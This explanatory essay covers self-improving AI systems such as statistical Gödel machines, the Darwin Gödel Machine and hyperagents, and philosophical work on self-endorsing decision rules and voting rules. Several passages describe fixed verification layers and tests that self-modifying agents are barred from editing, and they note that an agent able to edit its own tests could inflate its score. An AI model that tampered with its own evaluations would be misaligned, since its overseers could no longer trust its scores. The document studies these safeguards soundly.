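Each update speeds up one slow task and makes the program stop solving another. The gate accepts all five because the tested score rises each time, even though the program goes from solving every task to solving half of them. None of the candidates refers to the gate or is designed to fool it.

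Whether this is a loss depends on how useful a late answer is. If the plants have frozen by the time the program works out how to save them, the tested score is the better measure. If late answers are still useful, Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the tests with a longer time limit to reveal what the program has lost. They don't know how fast the loss could grow if the source of the proposals adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

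### Evidence instead of proof

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted proofs because the small risks of many separate changes add up. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, use statistical tests but control the total risk. The system has an error budget δ for its whole life, and the kth test may wrongly accept a change with probability at most

δ / (k(k + 1)).

With a budget of 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second about 0.83% and the tenth about 0.045%, so each test is stricter than the last. These amounts add up to 5% even if the tests go on forever, so the chance that the system *ever* accepts a change that isn't an improvement is at most 5%, provided that each test is valid.

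Stricter tests also miss more improvements. Wu and colleagues calculated that a test limited to 512 observations would detect a small improvement in a simulated task 28.7% of the time at a fixed error level of 5%, but only 4.6% of the time at the level allowed for the tenth test. In simulated runs of 40 rounds, the shared budget reduced the share of runs that wrongly accepted a change from about 4% to under 0.2%. Almost all of the errors it prevented were acceptances of changes that made no difference. When the largest available improvements were small, it also reduced the average number of useful changes accepted per run from 1.30 to 0.32.

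If every test has the same cap on this kind of evidence, the system will almost certainly accept only finitely many changes, however long it runs. The sequence of changes ends, but there is no useful limit on its length, as with the lines of successors that lose strength at each handover. For 512 observations, the limit on the expected number of accepted changes is 5% of 2⁵¹².

Wu and colleagues also tested the method on a task whose right answers they could calculate. In this task, a program estimates the areas under 36 curves and may change how finely it divides each one. The table gives results from 2,000 runs of 40 proposals each.

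| Rule for accepting changes | Runs with a wrong acceptance | Areas accurate enough at the end | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screening, then a separate 5% test each time | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then tests with a shared budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

The shared budget did no better than separate tests and used slightly more resources. When the estimates had to be ten times as accurate, all three rules that could accept changes gave the same result, and screening alone used by far the fewest resources. The budget provides a long-run guarantee, but these runs were too short or too easy for the guarantee to matter.

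In a more realistic trial, the system trained an image classifier. It accepted a lower learning rate, which raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points on 25,000 random draws from a pool of test images. It then continued training from the improved version and rejected a second proposal after finding no improvement. These two decisions show that the procedure can run, but they provide little evidence about its error rate.

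Wu and colleagues call the level that stays fixed the protected verification layer. It contains the scoring rule, the access to test data, the code for the statistical test and the record of the remaining budget. Proposals can't alter any of it. The test establishes less than a Gödel machine's proof would, because it compares how two versions score on a stated task and doesn't measure how each would later improve itself.

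### Editing the method of improvement

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) relies on testing and does not attempt a guarantee. It starts with a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software. The agent produces modified versions of its own code, and the system tests them on programming tasks, archives every working version, and picks versions from the archive to modify next, favoring those with high scores and few offspring. Mediocre versions stay available because a later improvement might build on them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report in *Hyperagents* (2026) that 80 rounds of this process raised the score on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%.

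In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that gets better at editing software should also get better at editing itself. But the agent doesn't decide what to improve. A step that people wrote in advance uses records of past attempts to set that goal. The agent can't edit this step, the tests or the rule for choosing parents, which together form the fixed level of the improvement method.

Zhang and colleagues point out that adding another system to improve this step would only move the problem up a level. Their hyperagents instead combine a task agent and a meta agent in one editable program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent modifies both the task agent and itself. The meta agent starts with little more than an instruction to modify any part of the code.

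They tried this on two tasks besides coding: predicting whether machine-learning conferences had accepted a paper, and writing the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. For the robot task, the systems practised on getting it to walk, and the final test was to get its body as high off the ground as possible. The table gives median scores from five runs of 100 rounds.

| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
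|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0 | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted to each task by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Existing solution written by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The first column overstates the improvement, because the starting agent scored 0 for not putting its answers in the required format. Random guesses in that format would have scored about 0.5. The hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine wasn't statistically significant. But they reached that level without anyone adapting them, and they did much better than versions whose meta agent couldn't change. On Polyglot, they improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, about as much as the original Darwin Gödel Machine.

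Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the method of improvement had itself improved. They took meta agents that had developed on the paper and robot tasks, stopped them from changing further, and gave them 50 rounds to produce a program for grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The median score rose from 0 to 0.630. The original meta agent made no progress in most runs. An experienced meta agent combined with an inexperienced task agent gained almost as much, 0.620, while the reverse combination gained only 0.100.

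The experienced meta agents had written themselves tools for tracking scores and keeping notes. One note recorded that a recent change had gone too far and made the paper reviewer accept 94% of papers. The next version had stricter criteria for rejection.

This is good evidence that the meta agents had learned something general about improving programs, though part of what they learned may have been how to notice and fix badly formatted answers, a fault the starting grader also had. Their experience also helped mostly in the early rounds. When all the hyperagents could keep editing their meta agents for 200 rounds, those with experience reached 0.640 and those without reached 0.610, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

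A hyperagent can replace its own meta agent without the kind of trust that Löb's theorem rules out. If the new meta agent is bad, its descendants get low scores, and the system can go back to an older version in the archive. A Gödel machine has no such archive, so it needs a proof more than a hyperagent does. But the archive helps only if the tests detect the damage and the hyperagents can't tamper with the tests or the archive.

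Partly for that reason, Zhang and colleagues didn't let the hyperagents change the tests, the task data, the underlying language model, the number of rounds or the rule for choosing parents. In one additional experiment, they kept the tests fixed but let the hyperagents edit the rule for choosing parents, which began as a random choice. In every run, the hyperagents soon replaced it with a version of a known method that gives extra weight to rarely tried options. The average score on the paper and robot tasks was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the human-written rule, although these differences weren't statistically significant.

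Some later systems change the tests too. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluators evolve together with the agents, within limited periods so that the tests don't change too quickly. Without some such restriction, a program that could edit its own tests could raise its score by making them easier, and the archive would keep that change as an improvement.

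## Does endorsing itself show that a decision rule is right?

A decision rule that supplies the standard for judging itself can endorse itself even if it is wrong, just as a program that can edit its own tests can pass them even if it has bugs. The extreme case is the rule "follow this rule", which gives anyone who obeys it no reason to stop. That remains true if we add a bad instruction, such as "water the tomatoes with seawater".

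Counter-induction also endorses itself. People who reason inductively expect patterns to continue, so they think a method that has often worked will probably work again, whereas counter-inductors expect patterns to break. In Yudkowsky's essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), someone asks such reasoners why they keep using a method that never works, and they reply, "Because it's never worked for us before!" They take its past failures as evidence that it will work next time.

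Suppose an inductor and a counter-inductor make opposite predictions each day about whether a heater will fail. After 20 days the inductor has been right 18 times and the counter-inductor twice. The inductor uses Laplace's rule of succession, which says that after R successes in n attempts, the chance of success on the next attempt is (R + 1)/(n + 2). The inductor therefore gives itself a 19/22, or 86%, chance of being right the next day, and gives the counter-inductor 3/22, or 14%. The counter-inductor uses the same formula but swaps successes and failures, so it gives itself 86% and the inductor 14%. Both endorse their own method equally strongly on the same evidence.

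Neither method was certain to endorse itself. If the inductor had been right only twice, each method would have rated the other at 86%. An agent that took this advice would switch methods and immediately get advice to switch back.

A rule's endorsement of itself is evidence that it is right only to the extent that bad rules endorse themselves less often than good ones. Suppose you think a rule is equally likely to be good or bad, and that good rules endorse themselves 95% of the time and bad ones 60% of the time. If the rule endorses itself, your confidence that it is good should rise from 50% to 61%. If it doesn't, your confidence should fall to 11%. But if bad rules of the kind you are checking always endorse themselves, as "follow this rule" does, self-endorsement can't raise your confidence. You also need a way to estimate these rates that doesn't rely on the rule you are checking.

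### How the scoring affects the result

Lewis argued that a method should at least recommend itself, but how many methods do so depends on how we measure accuracy. Suppose four forecasters give the chance of rain tomorrow as 0%, 40%, 70% and 100%. We count rain as 1 and no rain as 0, and penalise each forecaster by either the gap between forecast and result or the square of that gap. The 70% forecaster expects a squared penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 for their own forecast. The table shows the penalties that two of the forecasters expect for all four forecasts.

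| Forecast | Squared gap, expected by the 70% forecaster | Squared gap, expected by the 40% forecaster | Plain gap, expected by the 70% forecaster | Plain gap, expected by the 40% forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 40% | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

With squared gaps, all four forecasters recommend themselves, so the test eliminates nobody. With plain gaps, only the two who are certain recommend themselves. The 70% forecaster recommends the one certain of rain, and the 40% forecaster recommends the one certain it will stay dry.

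Lewis found a similar problem with a family of methods devised by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Each method adds λ imaginary items to the observed sample, divided equally among the possible kinds, and uses the resulting proportions as its probabilities. If you have drawn one red ball from an urn of red and white balls, the method with λ = 2 gives a chance of (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or two-thirds, that the next ball is red. The method with λ = 0 gives a chance of 1.

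Lewis measured accuracy by squared errors in estimating how common each kind is, and proved that exactly one method in the family recommends itself on any given sample. Before any observations, in a universe of N things, Lewis's formula for the method that λ recommends reduces to

λ′ = (N − 1)λ / (N + λ).

With N = 100, the method with λ = 2 recommends the method with λ = 1.94, which recommends the one with λ = 1.89, and so on down towards 0. Only the method with λ = 0 recommends itself, and it assigns probability 1 to any two things being of the same kind before anything has been observed.

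Lewis thought it would be plainly unreasonable to adopt the method with λ = 0, so he preferred to reject the measure of accuracy rather than the requirement that a method recommend itself. Spielman objected that Lewis's equations contained a conceptual error, and that once it is corrected, every admissible method in the family recommends itself. With N = 1,000,000, the method with λ = 2 recommends 1.999994 under the formula, which makes Spielman's claim easier to believe. In the later exchange, *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty*, Lewis still described self-recommendation as a condition of stable trust. But he had judged λ = 0 unreasonable without using the self-recommendation test, and then used that judgement to decide how the test should work.

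### Must a method be dogmatic about itself?

In *How to Disagree about How to Disagree*, Elga (2010) argues for a related requirement, that a consistent inductive method must be dogmatic about its own correctness. No possible evidence would lead such a method to recommend believing that it is incorrect.

The argument comes from a debate about disagreement. Suppose Alice and Bob have the same information and equally good judgement, but Alice thinks frost is 80% likely tonight and Bob thinks it is 40% likely. On a conciliatory view, each should move towards the other, perhaps to 60%. Now suppose Bob and many other sensible people reject this view and think people should keep their own opinions in such cases. If Alice gives their views enough weight, she will come to agree with them. Under the conciliatory view, she should then move to 60% but also believe that she should stay at 80%.

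Elga concludes that people should move toward the views of those who disagree with them about many things, including frost, but not about how to respond to disagreement. Elga defends this apparent special pleading with the example of a consumer magazine that always ranks itself first among consumer magazines. Its editors can't consistently recommend a toaster while claiming that a magazine with contrary advice about toasters is better.

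Blessenohl (2015), in *Self-Exempting Conciliationism is Arbitrary*, replies that consistency doesn't justify this combination of views. Someone who thinks people should never revise their views in response to disagreement can hold that position just as dogmatically. The usual reason for revising is that Bob's disagreement is evidence that Alice has made a mistake, and this seems to apply equally when they disagree about how to respond to disagreement.

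The philosopher John Pittard tried to supply the missing reason. If Alice becomes less confident in the conciliatory view because Bob rejects it, she is relying on the view he rejects to decide how to respond. If she stays confident, she avoids relying on it but ignores his conclusion. Respect for Bob's judgement therefore doesn't clearly favour either response. Blessenohl objects that the usual argument for becoming less confident is about evidence of error, which doesn't support treating respect for Bob's conclusion as equal to avoiding premises he rejects. Pittard's argument also doesn't explain why Alice should stay fully confident if Bob merely has some doubts. Philosophers still disagree about this, and Dixon (2024) notes in *No hope for conciliationism* that many of them consider the conciliatory view self-undermining.

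Elga's requirement is less restrictive than the word "dogmatic" suggests. The method "use forecaster A, but change to forecaster B if B does better over 100 days" can abandon A without ever recommending the belief that the whole method is incorrect. The method "always use A" can also be consistent. So consistency limits what a top-level procedure can recommend about itself, but doesn't determine which procedure an agent should have.

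### Theories that advise against themselves

Blessenohl points out that the conciliatory view might be true even if nobody can reasonably believe it while so many able philosophers reject it. Derek Parfit made a similar point about theories of rationality and morality in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

Parfit borrows a case from the economist Thomas Schelling. An armed robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him irrational for a while, so that threats no longer influence him and the robber has nothing to gain by making them. Taking the drug is rational even though it will make him act irrationally. A theory of rationality can therefore imply that someone should become a person who doesn't follow it.

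Parfit calls a theory self-effacing if, according to the theory itself, everyone should believe some other theory instead. He argues that this doesn't make the theory false. Suppose Satan makes belief in the true theory of rationality have bad effects, as judged by that theory. People would then have good reason to believe something else, but Satan's interference wouldn't change which theory is true. A defender of causal decision theory can similarly argue that the theory isn't false just because an agent following it would want to rewrite itself before facing Newcomb's problem.

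This need not conflict with Lewis, because he and Parfit are discussing different things. Lewis's methods are meant to produce accurate beliefs, so if a method estimates that a rival is more accurate, it estimates that the rival does this job better. In Parfit's cases, a theory recommends a change because of the effects of believing or following it, and those effects may have little to do with whether the theory correctly describes what people have reason to do. The delivery firm's program predicted that a rival planning rule would get more parcels delivered on time. This gave the firm a reason to doubt its current planning rule, but not to doubt that it should want parcels to arrive on time.

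So an agent may need to replace a procedure that advises against itself, but it can keep the standard that led to this advice. It should also be careful how it makes the change. The man's drug wears off, so he can reason normally again after the robber leaves. An agent that took a permanent drug, or deleted its old standard along with its old procedure, might never notice that the reason for the change had disappeared.

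### Judging reasoning by that same reasoning

If someone keeps asking Yudkowsky why he believes the sun will rise tomorrow, he appeals first to past sunrises, then to the laws of physics, then to a preference for simple explanations, and then to the past success of that preference. At that point his answers become circular, because the appeal to past success assumes that the future will resemble the past.

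Yudkowsky thinks the loop is unavoidable but doesn't excuse anyone from asking questions. Instead of declaring an assumption off limits, a person could keep examining it with all their intelligence, even though that intelligence partly depends on the assumption. Handing the question to a computer program wouldn't avoid the loop, because the person would still be using their own judgement to decide whether to trust the program.

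This kind of examination can find faults as well as offer reassurance. Human brains evolved for life on the savanna, which is a reason to distrust them about mathematics. There is also a reason to trust them about ordinary patterns, because natural selection would quickly have eliminated brains that expected every pattern to break. Yudkowsky contrasts this explanation with a sheet of paper that says everything on it is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. The text endorses itself, but nothing connects it with the actual mass of helium.

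Critics can call Yudkowsky's argument circular. Sosna (2021), in *Epistemic Circularity and Non-Inferential Justification*, explains that philosophers traditionally call an argument epistemically circular if a person's justification for believing its premises depends on its conclusion being true. The argument from natural selection fits this description. Fossils and experiments support the theory of evolution only if people can learn from past observations, which is what the argument is meant to show. The philosopher Wesley Salmon says that people's confidence in a kind of inference has nothing to do with whether they are justified in using it. A counter-inductor could draw the opposite conclusion from the same fossils.

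Yudkowsky doesn't claim to have an argument that would persuade the counter-inductor or a mind with no habits of reasoning at all. He thinks people can usually tell honest reflection from circular logic by common sense, but admits that a determined person could describe a scrap of paper saying "Trust me" as a reflective loop. He seems to concede that although an inductor has reasons to prefer induction, those reasons have no force for someone who rejects it.

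The practice is still worthwhile, because a reasoner who uses an assumption can also discover that it is wrong. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, you draw nine balls from an urn and get three red and six white. If you think each ball has the same unknown chance of being red, and that every value of that chance was equally likely to begin with, you should give the next ball a 4/11 chance of being red. If you think the urn started with ten balls of each colour, you should give it a 7/11 chance, because seven of the eleven remaining balls are red. You can't tell from the draws so far which assumption to make, but if you eventually draw a 21st ball, you will know that the second one was wrong. Yudkowsky similarly observes that people who lose their religion are still believers when they notice that their prayers go unanswered.

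### When voting rules choose voting rules

A group can choose a voting rule by voting, but it needs a rule for that vote too. If the voters care only about which option wins, they will rank rules by the options those rules would pick. Koray (2000), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, studied which rules would pick themselves in such a vote.

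Koray and Slinko, in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, give an example with three voters and five options. Under the Borda count, each voter gives 4 points to their favourite option, 3 to the next, and so on down to 0.

| Option | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

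B wins under the Borda count. Suppose the group then uses the Borda count to choose between the Borda count and the rule "voter 1 decides", a dictatorship that would pick A. Voters 1 and 2 prefer A to B, so the dictatorship gets their two points and beats the Borda count, which gets one point from voter 3. But a group that already used the dictatorship would keep it, because voter 1 can't do better than a rule that always picks voter 1's favourite.

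In another of their examples, four rules that disagree about the winner all pick themselves. Nineteen voters rank four options as follows.

| Number of voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, C, B, D |
| 4 | B, A, C, D |
| 5 | C, A, B, D |
| 6 | D, B, A, C |

- The Borda count picks A.
- A rule that picks whichever option beats each of the others head to head picks B.
- A run-off between the two options with the most first places picks C.
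- Simply counting first places picks D.

When these voters rank the rules, they rank each rule where they ranked the option it picks. The rankings therefore match those in the first vote, and every rule picks itself. The group learns nothing from this about which rule to use.

Koray asks for much more: a rule must pick itself whatever the voters prefer and whatever finite list of rivals it faces. Voters are indifferent between rules that pick the same option, and the rule only has to win under at least one way of breaking these ties. Koray considers rules that treat all options alike and choose any option that every voter ranks first. With three or more options, the only such rules that always pick themselves are dictatorships.

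Koray and Slinko point out that this test includes rivals that no society would consider, so they exclude rules that ever choose an option when another would be better for everyone. With at least three voters, only one further kind of rule then passes the test. It rules out every option that is worse for everyone than some other option, then picks the remaining option that a particular voter likes least. The test therefore still rejects familiar rules such as the Borda count.

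### Constitutions that nobody votes to change

Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, require only that a rule not lose to a rival when the group uses that rule to decide whether to switch. Each rule is a quota, the minimum number of supporters a proposal needs to pass. The voters choose a quota before they know the proposals, but each voter has a known chance of supporting change and wants to be on the winning side.

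Their example of a society with no stable quota has five voters. Three have a 1/2 chance of supporting change, the fourth has a 3/8 chance, and the fifth has a 3/16 chance. The first three prefer a quota of 2. If exactly two people support a change, each of these three has a 50.3% chance of being one of them, so they would slightly prefer it to pass. The fourth voter prefers a quota of 3 and the fifth a quota of 4.

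| Current quota | Proposed quota | Voters in favour | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Every quota has enough opponents to replace it, so the group could keep changing between 2 and 3 forever.

Passing this test doesn't mean that a quota is good for the group. Barberà and Jackson describe a society of 16 in which five people each have a 1% chance of supporting change and the other eleven each have a 99% chance. Quotas of 6, 12, 13 and 14 are stable. Majority rule, with a quota of 9, gives people the outcome they want most often on average, but it isn't stable because the eleven likely supporters of change would vote for a lower quota.

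Many societies use a separate and stricter rule for changing the voting rule. The five voters could keep a quota of 2 for ordinary proposals but require three votes to change it. Only two want to raise the quota and none wants to lower it, so it would be stable. California had the opposite arrangement. School bonds needed a two-thirds majority, but a simple majority could change that requirement. In 2000, voters lowered it to 55%, with 53.4% in favour.

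A separate amendment rule raises the question of how to amend *that* rule. Barberà and Jackson assume that the same rule governs all higher levels, though they note that one could study a longer series of rules for changing rules.

### From voters to a single agent

An agent with one consistent ranking of outcomes is in the same position as Koray's dictator. If it can work out what each rule would choose, it will rank no rule above "choose what I rank highest". This result is almost trivial, and it assumes that a rule matters only through the option it picks. The assumption fails if a predictor rewards or punishes agents for the rule they use, or if one rule takes much more computing than another.

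Koray's theorem has more bearing on an agent with several conflicting standards, such as averaging, worst-case reasoning and best-case reasoning. We can treat each standard as a voter. If the agent combines only the standards' rankings, and requires its method of combining them to always pick itself under Koray's conditions, it must always follow a single standard. It can avoid this by also using how much better one option is than another by each standard, as Trammell's approach to uncertainty about standards does, but then it needs a shared scale. It could also stop requiring its rule to win against every possible rival, which seems unreasonable to ask of any rule.

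The endless changes between quotas 2 and 3 also depend on disagreement, because different voters support each change. A single agent with a consistent ranking of the quotas would move to the one it ranked highest and stay there. But an agent whose standards conflict, or whose preferences change from one moment to the next, could keep switching in the same way.

Such an agent could adopt a stricter rule for changing its procedure than for making ordinary choices. Barberà and Jackson prove that majority rule for ordinary decisions, with unanimity for amendments, is stable in every society of the kind they study. An agent that changed its procedure only when all its standards agreed could be similarly stable, but a single mistaken standard could prevent it from correcting a bad procedure.
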